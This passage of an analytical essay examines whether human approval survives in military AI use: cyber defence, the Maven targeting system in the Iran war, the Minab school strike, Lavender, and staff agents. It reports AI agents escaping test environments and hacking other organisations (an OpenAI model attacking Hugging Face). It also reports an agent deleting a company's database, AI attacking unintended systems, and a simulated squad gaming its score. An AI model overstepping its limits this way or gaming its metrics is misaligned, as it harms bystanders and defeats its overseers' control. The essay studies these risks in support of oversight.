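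Blocking everything suspicious would be quick, but false alarms soon outnumber real ones because most traffic is harmless. Take an invented network with a million connections a day, of which 100 are hostile:

| Setting | Hostile connections blocked | Legitimate connections blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
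| Cautious: catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.001% of the rest | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Even the sensitive setting makes sense if an intrusion would do more than about ten times as much harm as a few minutes without a connection. That is usually the case, but not for the link between a radar and a missile battery during a raid. The Army therefore wants administrators to be able to adjust the thresholds, undo the agents' commands, and stop "pending" actions at the higher levels within seconds. The last requirement suggests that administrators would have a short time to veto the more drastic responses before they take effect.

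An undo button can restore a connection, but not a warning that failed to arrive while the connection was down. In April 2026 the software company PocketOS said an AI coding agent had deleted its main database and all the backups stored with it in nine seconds, according to Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*. An enemy might also trigger the automatic response by making a command post's traffic look hostile, so that the defence cuts off its own headquarters.

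### Repairing software

A patch repairs the flaw itself, so it also stops intruders who haven't been blocked. Phones and web browsers already install many patches without asking their owners, but someone at the manufacturer has normally approved them first. DARPA has held two contests to see whether machines could handle the whole patching process themselves.

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, autonomous systems found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the later AI Cyber Challenge, calls the earlier contest a proof of concept on a "contrived computer architecture". The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, which is part of much of the world's infrastructure. Its rules prohibited human interaction while the systems ran, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025).

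For the final in August 2025, the organisers hid 70 artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the seven teams' systems found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA has also published rates of 86 and 68 per cent, which are consistent with dividing the same counts by 63, the number of challenges in the final given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. A successful task cost about $152.

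These totals include flaws that only one of the seven teams' systems found, so an army that bought a single system would have had lower totals. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Models have improved much since then, so the gaps between one system and all seven, and between C and Java, have probably narrowed.

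The contest showed that machines can write many repairs without help, and no person approved anything while it ran. Afterwards, the teams reported the real flaws to the software's maintainers, who still had to approve a patch before it could reach users.

### Is human review a handicap?

The case for dropping approval rests on how quickly attackers now use a newly disclosed flaw. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first observed attack using it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The tracker projected an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. It counts the first attack on any target, so a particular network may have more time to respond. The network may also have no time at all if attackers knew of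 the flaw before its disclosure.

By July 2026, researchers had also found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of break-ins, according to *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Several AI companies have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face, and an Army official called the attack a "reality check". An AI intruder that does not wait for a person to read each result can move on at once, and its operator can run many copies overnight. Defenders should therefore expect less time between the first sign of an intrusion and the damage, and more simultaneous intrusions.

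An article in The Cipher Brief argues that, against an opponent who has taken people out of the decision, human review can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". It adds that many reviews no longer work as safeguards. Microsoft once had engineers in China maintain US government cloud systems, with American "digital escorts" formally entering the changes. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering, so their approval slowed the work and caught little.

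Waiting for approval of a repair changes the result only if the attack comes during the delay that approval adds. Suppose a machine writes a patch in 45 minutes, testing and installing it takes 3 hours, and approval takes another 2 hours. The repair is ready after 5 hours 45 minutes with approval and 3 hours 45 minutes without it. If the attack comes a day after disclosure, the defender is in time even with approval. If it comes after an hour, the patch is late even without approval, and the defender has to rely on blocking until it is ready.

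That interval grows with the delay. An organisation whose approval board meets every fortnight would lose to almost any attacker, but it could convene the board immediately instead of abolishing it. Approval may not be its main problem. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the Pentagon's cyber defence, says decades of delayed maintenance have left its networks in "potential peril", according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*.

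The Cipher Brief article supports letting software act alone where the effects are reversible and contained, but treats lethal strikes differently. It gives patching an isolated system as an example of a lower-risk decision. By that test, the case for automation is good for blocks, fair for repairs, and poor for most attacks on other people's networks.

### What Cyber Command and the Army allow

US Cyber Command directs the military's defensive and offensive cyber operations. In April 2026 Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then its chief AI officer, told Sabin that the command was testing different levels of oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". That does not rule out a tool with a human on the loop. He also said commanders would know about hospitals and schools before training a model to "hack an entire country", and would check that the model followed their instructions.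 This is approval in advance, much like a jammer's list of forbidden frequencies.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, gave a firmer assurance in October, saying "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). But a board inside his command decides which tasks agents may later do without supervision, and Eubank has spoken of learning to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

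His use of "in the loop" also seems looser than the definition used here. The teams of agents check in with human teams daily, and Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each daily check covers three months of an officer's work. Nobody can approve every step of that work in advance or repeat much of it afterwards. For now the risk is fairly small, because much of the work is searching the Army's own network for intruders. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported in August that 17 teams were doing that job, some of them made up of agents. In October Eubank said none of the agents had strayed.

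Another Army programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is meant mainly for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes documents that describe agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Army has chosen a bid, but the programme is still at an early stage.

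An officer could approve ECHOTRIBBLE's target without knowing how the agent would reach it. Unlike an interceptor, which flies through empty air, an agent might pass through computers that belong to a bank or a neutral country. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that AI systems had already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. The Hugging Face incident supports his concern.

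The number of operations does not yet make approval impractical. Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025 (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026), which would mean about 22 approvals a day even if every mission had been an attack. But agents could quickly raise the number of operations. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command's request for one AI programme grew from $5 million to $138 million in a year. According to the budget documents, the command must respond to threats faster than human operators alone can.

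So far, the command's leaders have sought speed by shortening chains of approval. General Joshua Rudd runs both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service. In April, he told senators that holding both posts lets him decide "at the speed of war" (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). He added that allies were also pursuing AI and autonomy, but this does not show whether any of them lets software attack without approval.

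The strictest published rule covers private companies. In August 2026 President Trump authorised a programme in which vetted American firms may attack foreign cybercriminals on the government's behalf. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) requires one official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security to review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before anyone acts. They may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) reads the memorandum as giving companies no right to "hack back" on their own. The memorandum does not bind Cyber Command, but it shows that the government wants more attacks and still wants officials to approve each one.

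### Why seconds rarely decide an attack

A defender can block a hostile connection without knowing who is behind it, but has to identify the attacker before retaliating, which can take far longer. Rudd notes that foreign adversaries frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. Software that automatically struck back at the apparent source of an attack could therefore disable an innocent American company. If each identification had a 90 per cent chance of being right, ten automatic counterattacks would have a 65 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrong party.

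Requiring human approval only helps if the approver waits for better evidence. Under the August memorandum, officials must assume that a foreign criminal group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This assumption makes approval easier, but if it is wrong, an American company will have attacked part of a foreign state. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about these risks of escalation and mistaken attribution. If an operation hits an American by mistake, the memorandum's remedy is to stop, limit the harm and notify the government, which happens only after damage has been done.

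Attackers also tend to prepare long before they strike. According to Rudd, Chinese operators gain access to American infrastructure so that they are in position for a later crisis. An American team preparing in the same way would have months for lawyers and commanders to examine the target and the likely side effects. The final order might take a minute, but the attacker chooses when to give it, so a slow approval usually does little harm.

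There are exceptions, and faster defence will produce more of them. If an opponent's software can repair itself within an hour, it may close the flaw a prepared attack depends on, so commanders may feel they have to use their access before they lose it. An agent inside a closed network, like the drone whose video link has failed, may have plenty of time but no safe way to ask for permission, since the message could reveal the agent. Its commander can approve the target, the permitted effects and an expiry time before sending it in, but cannot approve each action it takes in response to what it finds there.

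## What has speed done to approval of planned air strikes?

An air force planning to bomb depots and command posts usually chooses when to strike. US planners have for decades allowed 72 hours to prepare each day's sorties, according to CSET, so an hour spent approving a target would rarely delay the bombing. The pressure on approval comes from software that can now propose targets much faster than a small staff can examine them. A commander who wants to hit them all has to add staff, slow down or spend less time examining each one.

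### From a satellite image to a strike order

The main American tool for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to bring AI to the armed forces, and every regional US command now uses it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses official demonstrations and Palantir documents to explain how the system works. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse.

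1. Maven puts the image on a shared map, along with drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. A computer-vision model finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it.
3. An analyst checks the label. If it is right, the launcher can become a proposed target.
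4. The software ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit the launcher. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The user picks one and orders the strike. In a real headquarters, the proposal would normally go to a commander with the authority to approve it, often with a lawyer's advice.
6. Drones or satellites show whether the strike worked.

If nobody acts at step 5, nothing launches, so Maven as CSIS describes it is decision support and the human is in the loop.

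Language models let analysts question Maven in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Commanders can also ask for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude for this, though the company and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the contract.

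The commander at step 5 may depend on the software more than the sequence suggests. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists estimating civilian casualties among the tasks that AI tools support. If one platform has identified the target, chosen the weapon and estimated the harm, the commander is judging a case that the software assembled. The analyst at step 3 is then the main independent check. Analysts had many errors to correct a few years ago, when Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather. Newer models are probably much better.

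### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tried out Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSET reports that 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those 2,000 worked in the cell that handled urgent targets, which had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the corps roughly matched that cell's performance in the exercises, but the comparison includes no count of wrong targets.

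Most of the time saved probably came from work that involved little judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes at that ratio, software that cut the gathering time by nine tenths would reduce the total to less than 13 minutes, with analysis still taking 3. Targeting can therefore become almost eight times faster without anybody thinking faster or skipping a check.

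People who gather data also read some of it, so an officer carrying a printout from one terminal to another might notice that two databases disagree about a building. A staff of 20 that no longer carries printouts may not realise it has lost this safeguard, because nobody designed it as one.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports a total of more than 2,000 by 5 March, and O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month. The average after the first day was therefore a little over 400 targets a day.

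It is unclear how many of these targets AI found. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Central Command claimed less, saying that its AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn statement that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours (Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*), but this does not separate targets a model discovered from ones already on file. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and many targets in an opening attack on known bases would be neither unknown nor moving.

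Officials have consistently said that humans approve strikes. "Humans will always make final decisions", wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, in a post that CSET quotes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to CNN. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) agrees that human judgment remained central to targeting. No public evidence contradicts the claim that a human approval step existed, but RUSI found the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

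A simple calculation can show how much time reviewers might have had. If there were 20 of them, a number borrowed from the Army exercise, and they worked 12-hour shifts, ten would be on duty at any time. With no breaks and one reviewer per target, they would have a combined 14,400 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | Where the number comes from | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Rough average after the first day | 36 minutes |
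| 1,000 | The first 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | Reported capacity with language models | Just under 3 minutes |

The numbers of targets are reported figures, but the reviewers and their shifts are invented. The last row uses a figure from the reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. US forces have struck far fewer than the system can process.

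Fourteen minutes for each target is far longer than a warship's officer gets, and a headquarters could easily allow more time. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour would take 84 reviewers, about 4 per cent of the 2003 cell's staff. Fixed targets can also be reviewed before the war. If the same 20 people had spent the previous 30 days on the first day's list, they would have had more than seven hours for each target. A mobile launcher that appears during the fighting can't be reviewed in advance, but reviewers could move it to the front of the queue.

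Slowing the preparation would therefore have done little harm. Slowing the attack itself might have done more, since the opening strikes caught Iran's leaders before they could hide and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It is less clear what the pace achieved after that. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war is the largest recent test of the idea that the faster side wins. That side has not yet won, though a slower campaign might have gone worse.

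### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Some counts are higher.

Officials initially called AI an "unlikely" cause, though many people had immediately suspected it. According to preliminary findings that the New York Times obtained and Gizmodo summarised, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed the information to Central Command. Semafor's sources also blamed people. The site was part of a Revolutionary Guard complex already in the military's files, so the military did not need software to find it.

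The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, later attributed the error in the file mainly to a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as a military facility seven years later.

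In September 2026, a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review again drew attention to AI's role. Erfan's summary lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. According to 凤凰网, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

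The reported findings don't support some headlines' claim that AI caused the strike. Erfan's headline has the Pentagon blaming AI, and the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* names Palantir's software as the origin of the attack. In none of these accounts did Maven misidentify a school as a barracks. People had made that error years earlier by not updating a database, and others then relied on a check that the software apparently did not perform. This differs from the automation bias in the aircraft experiments, where participants could follow bad advice, because some staff in Minab seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was current.

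The Pentagon has been slow to settle the question. In July lawmakers demanded that it release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN found that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 16 September witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They may well be right, but their testimony cannot establish what happened in Minab. That requires the records of the people who put the school on the target list and approved the strike.

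The mistake had been in the database for years, and the United States chose the date of the attack, so reviewers had more than seconds to catch it. Semafor, citing a Reuters report, notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A reviewer could have checked those listings or a recent satellite image in 14 minutes, but would have learned nothing by rereading the same database entry for an hour.

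*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. Neither happened on a day with a thousand targets, which is good evidence that the US military can make terrible mistakes even at a slow pace.

Approving more targets still leads to more mistakes, even if each target gets as much care as before. Suppose one approved target in 1,000 is a serious mistake, a rate invented for illustration. A month at 100 targets a day, or about 3,000 targets, would lead to about three mistakes, and 13,000 targets would lead to about 13. To keep the number at three, reviewers would have to cut their error rate by more than three-quarters.

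Meanwhile, the Pentagon was cutting the staff who might have helped. Its inspector general found that it had defunded programmes to prevent civilian harm, according to *Warren, Colleagues Press Hegseth on Pentagon Gutting Civilian Protection Efforts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. RUSI thought such cuts had probably made the Minab error more likely. Software that saves thousands of hours of data gathering could have freed far more time than those checks needed.

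### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known allegation that approval has become a formality concerns Israel. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man.

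That check catches an error only if the software has marked a woman. It would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone, and Abraham's sources said that Lavender made mistakes of this kind. They also said that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time in a sample. If that rate held for the whole list, around 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed wrongly.

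The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and Israel's directives.

The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender does, but their accounts of approval could both be true. An army can require an independent examination while its officers, under pressure, spend 20 seconds on it. The officers were anonymous, the military was defending itself, and outsiders have no log of reviews to calculate an average time. Neither side describes Lavender ordering an attack by itself, so by the test used here, the approval step survived in Gaza, even if the officers are right that it was worth very little.

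The military chose the 20-second pace; the enemy did not impose it. Abraham's sources blamed superiors who kept demanding more targets. At that pace, the ten reviewers on duty in the earlier example could get through 37,000 names in less than a day. At 14 minutes per name, they would need 37 days, or about nine days with four times as many people. A suspect might leave a building while an officer was checking, but officers could have examined the evidence that he was a militant long before anybody located him.

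### What the revised American doctrine allows

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had quietly approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April. The Pentagon has not published the new version. According to the summary in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), existing rules assume that a person initiates each action, while the new version envisages systems in which AI could initiate some steps under human supervision.

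*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), from the Chinese service of Russia's state agency Sputnik, says that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require American forces to start using fully autonomous systems. Amoussou's summary contains nothing so strong, and Sputnik has an interest in making American policy sound alarming. If the doctrine does say this, it officially supports the argument that speed may require autonomy, and applies it to targeting in general, where the attacker usually sets the pace.

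The Air Force has already aligned its targeting doctrine with the joint version. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions and new requirements for limiting civilian harm, which seem inconsistent with the inspector general's findings. Its entry on targeting does not mention AI.

A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That describes current tools, but the disputed passage is about later ones, and "initiate" could mean several things. An AI system could initiate an action by noticing a launcher and sending a drone for a closer look, or by matching a weapon to a target and showing the match to the commander without being asked. In both cases, a person would still have to approve any strike. Another system might send the strike order to an aircraft unless the commander objected within two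 minutes. That system would also be acting "under human supervision", but the strike could go ahead without anyone approving it.

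## Will language-model staff agents move from advising to executing?

Choosing targets is a small part of a headquarters' work. Its staff also request fuel, schedule convoys, reroute aircraft, ask for satellite images and write summaries for the commander. If software did these tasks without approval, few people would call it an autonomous weapon. Most of the tasks would also fall outside Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons, even though some of them indirectly affect what a weapon does.

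A staff agent is a language-model program that does planning, intelligence or coordination work for a headquarters. Unlike a simple chatbot, it can operate other software, for example to search a database or fill in a supply request. If it also has permission to send the request, it moves from decision support to execution.

### What the agents do now

Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, covers most current uses. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) dates the contract to March 2025 and lists Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril among the companies involved. They are building language-model software to search large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and compare courses of action in automated wargames. A course of action is a proposed way to carry out a mission, such as which aircraft attack, when and from which direction.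 The software will first serve the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. Drinkall says the design includes a human in the loop, so a draft should become an order only when an officer issues it.

The Army Research Laboratory has a similar tool called COA-GPT, which lets planners sketch their intentions on a shared map. It was part of the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT could cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, but the article gives no test results and describes the software as experimental.

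At Fort Carson, Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division has trained AI models to examine sensor data and nominate targets. The commander then decides whether to order artillery fire, according to Heininger (2025) in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

Some planning tools don't use a language model. AGAMOTTO, a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, uses reinforcement learning. It controls a simulated squad of about ten soldiers, starting with more or less random movements and learning from a score. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, gave it six hours, roughly the time a squad or platoon leader has for planning, on a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000. He trained five versions to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village. All five finished training within four hours, but four killed nobody, and the fifth did too poorly to count as a success.

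Three of those four still averaged about 8 points per run. Corbett's scoring rules give a bonus of 5 for destroying the enemy squad, but a squad that kills nobody can earn points only by moving closer to the enemy, so the software was scoring well without doing its job. Corbett thinks it probably settled too early on a mediocre approach, and he proposes starting from the squad leader's own plan instead.

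### Two descriptions of Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

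Five months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had described the project more broadly in a 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, his name for the Department of Defense. He wanted agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department's AI office still uses that phrase on its website.

The two descriptions are compatible, since an agent can support the execution of a kill chain by telling an officer which aircraft has enough fuel to reach the target. But the June statement describes the current product, and its most specific promise covers only selecting and striking targets. An agent could send a drone to look at a suspected launcher, or send ammunition to a battery, without breaking that promise. The promise about commanders is broader, but a commander who has approved a whole class of actions in advance could still claim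 to be in charge of them.

Hegseth's strategy gives project leaders a reason to remove approval steps, though it does not order anyone to. Project leaders must report every month on how fast they deploy software and how long an operational cycle takes. An approval step lengthens the cycle, but the mistakes it prevents do not appear in that measurement. The strategy also treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where a system does not fully pursue the aims its users intend.

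### Ten plans in eight seconds

The best public evidence on what such tools add comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop. Each of the first three experiments dealt with one of those 13. Over two weeks in Las Vegas, programmers wrote a tool for that decision and improved it with advice from military crews. The organisers compared performance with and without the tools. They have not named the companies involved, and some of the tools may not use language models.

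| Experiment | Decision | People alone | Software, or people using it | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Should this object become a target? | Not published | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon suits the target? | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | What is the full course of action? | 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |
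| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in that time | Not published |

The figure for the speed gain in DASH 1 comes from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. For DASH 2, six companies and a military team built tools that returned a ranked list of weapons for each target, often with reasons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) got the times in the table from Major General Robert Claude and calculated that the software was 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team ran the experiment, gave the gain as sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

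Some of the options looked sound but would not have worked. The general's example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather. Such a weapon might suit the target in every other way, so an officer has to consider the clouds to spot the problem. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that one tool's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and that a single fix would have raised that above 90.

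A person can check the options without cancelling the gain in speed. Suppose 70 per cent of them are sound and an officer needs a minute to check each one. If she works down the list and stops at the first sound option, she needs 1.4 checks on average. That takes about a minute and a half, which is still ten times faster than the unaided crew. But she must remember to consider factors such as cloud cover when she checks.

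However, she cannot check every solution. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. Checking the roughly 300 solutions for a single problem would take her five hours, so in practice the software's ranking would determine which few she saw.

DASH 3 asked for complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel and routes. The comparison between 97 and 48 per cent comes from Henley's Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Ohlund's interview in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains why it overstates the software's advantage. The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their training, put them under pressure and made them absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, while the company with the best tool had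 reformatted all of it for its software.

The Air Force has not published the other tools' success rates. A lieutenant who took part told Henley that some of the output was "about 80% solutions". The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff added closed airfields and delays by hand. It is therefore unclear whether the tools would have avoided the mistake with the infrared weapon. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

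In MASH, the Air Force linked tools from different companies so that one tool's output became the next one's input. One captain's team completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Ohlund was still analysing the data when he spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). A later experiment, in July 2026, changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports plans to move proven tools onto classified networks but gives no error rates.

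Small error rates compound when tools work in sequence. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrects their mistakes, 91 per cent of the final results are right. Across all 13 battle-management decisions, that falls to 67 per cent. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-network programmes, prefers narrow uses of AI because people then have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. An officer who sees only the end of a chain is less likely to notice an error at the start.

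### How a resupply request loses its approval step

None of these programmes has publicly described an agent that sends operational orders without approval. But a headquarters could come to use one gradually, without anyone deciding to automate lethal force. Suppose an air-defence battery fires most of its interceptors during a night raid. At 6 a.m. a sergeant logs that 12 are left. Loading a convoy at the nearest depot takes two hours, and the drive takes four. The division's staff handle 200 supply requests a day.

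1. The agent notices the low number, drafts a request for 16 interceptors and plans the convoy's route. A logistics officer spends ten minutes on the draft, moves the convoy off a road within range of enemy artillery and sends the request. So far, the agent is only decision support.
2. After a month, the officers find that they change only one draft in a hundred. Their commander signs a standing approval for requests of up to 16 interceptors, as long as the depot keeps at least 50. The next such request goes out at 6.01 a.m. and nobody reads it first.
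3. Each request leads to further messages that reserve a road, order fuel and arrange an escort. These follow a template, so the staff let the agent send them automatically, although an escort takes soldiers away from guarding something else.
4. Requests above the limits still need approval, but the agent now collects them in a list. The officer approves 30 at once before her morning meeting. One of them takes the last spare interceptors from a battery that protects a bridge.
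5. Another company's agent maintains the air-defence plan, with a standing approval for minor adjustments. When it reads that the first battery will have only 12 interceptors until noon, it shrinks the area the battery defends to save ammunition.

Patriot's computer ignores missiles that will land outside the defended area. If this battery's computer does the same, a town just beyond the new boundary has lost its protection. The sergeant might have caused this by typing 12 instead of 21. No agent has selected or struck a target, so the Pentagon would still have kept its most specific promise about Agent Network.

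The chain could also end with a weapon firing. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss in 2003, an officer ordered launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, and a battery in automatic mode fired. An agent with permission to send routine readiness orders could cause an unintended launch in the same way.

The staff in this example gave up each approval because it seemed a waste of an officer's time, not because an enemy was too fast. One safeguard is to require a person to approve any message that changes what a weapon defends or whether it can fire, even if the sender has a standing approval for "minor adjustments".

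That safeguard works only if somebody knows which agents act on which messages. Many Pentagon offices are building their own agents, and one intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, expects governing them all to be nearly impossible, according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

### The case for letting agents act

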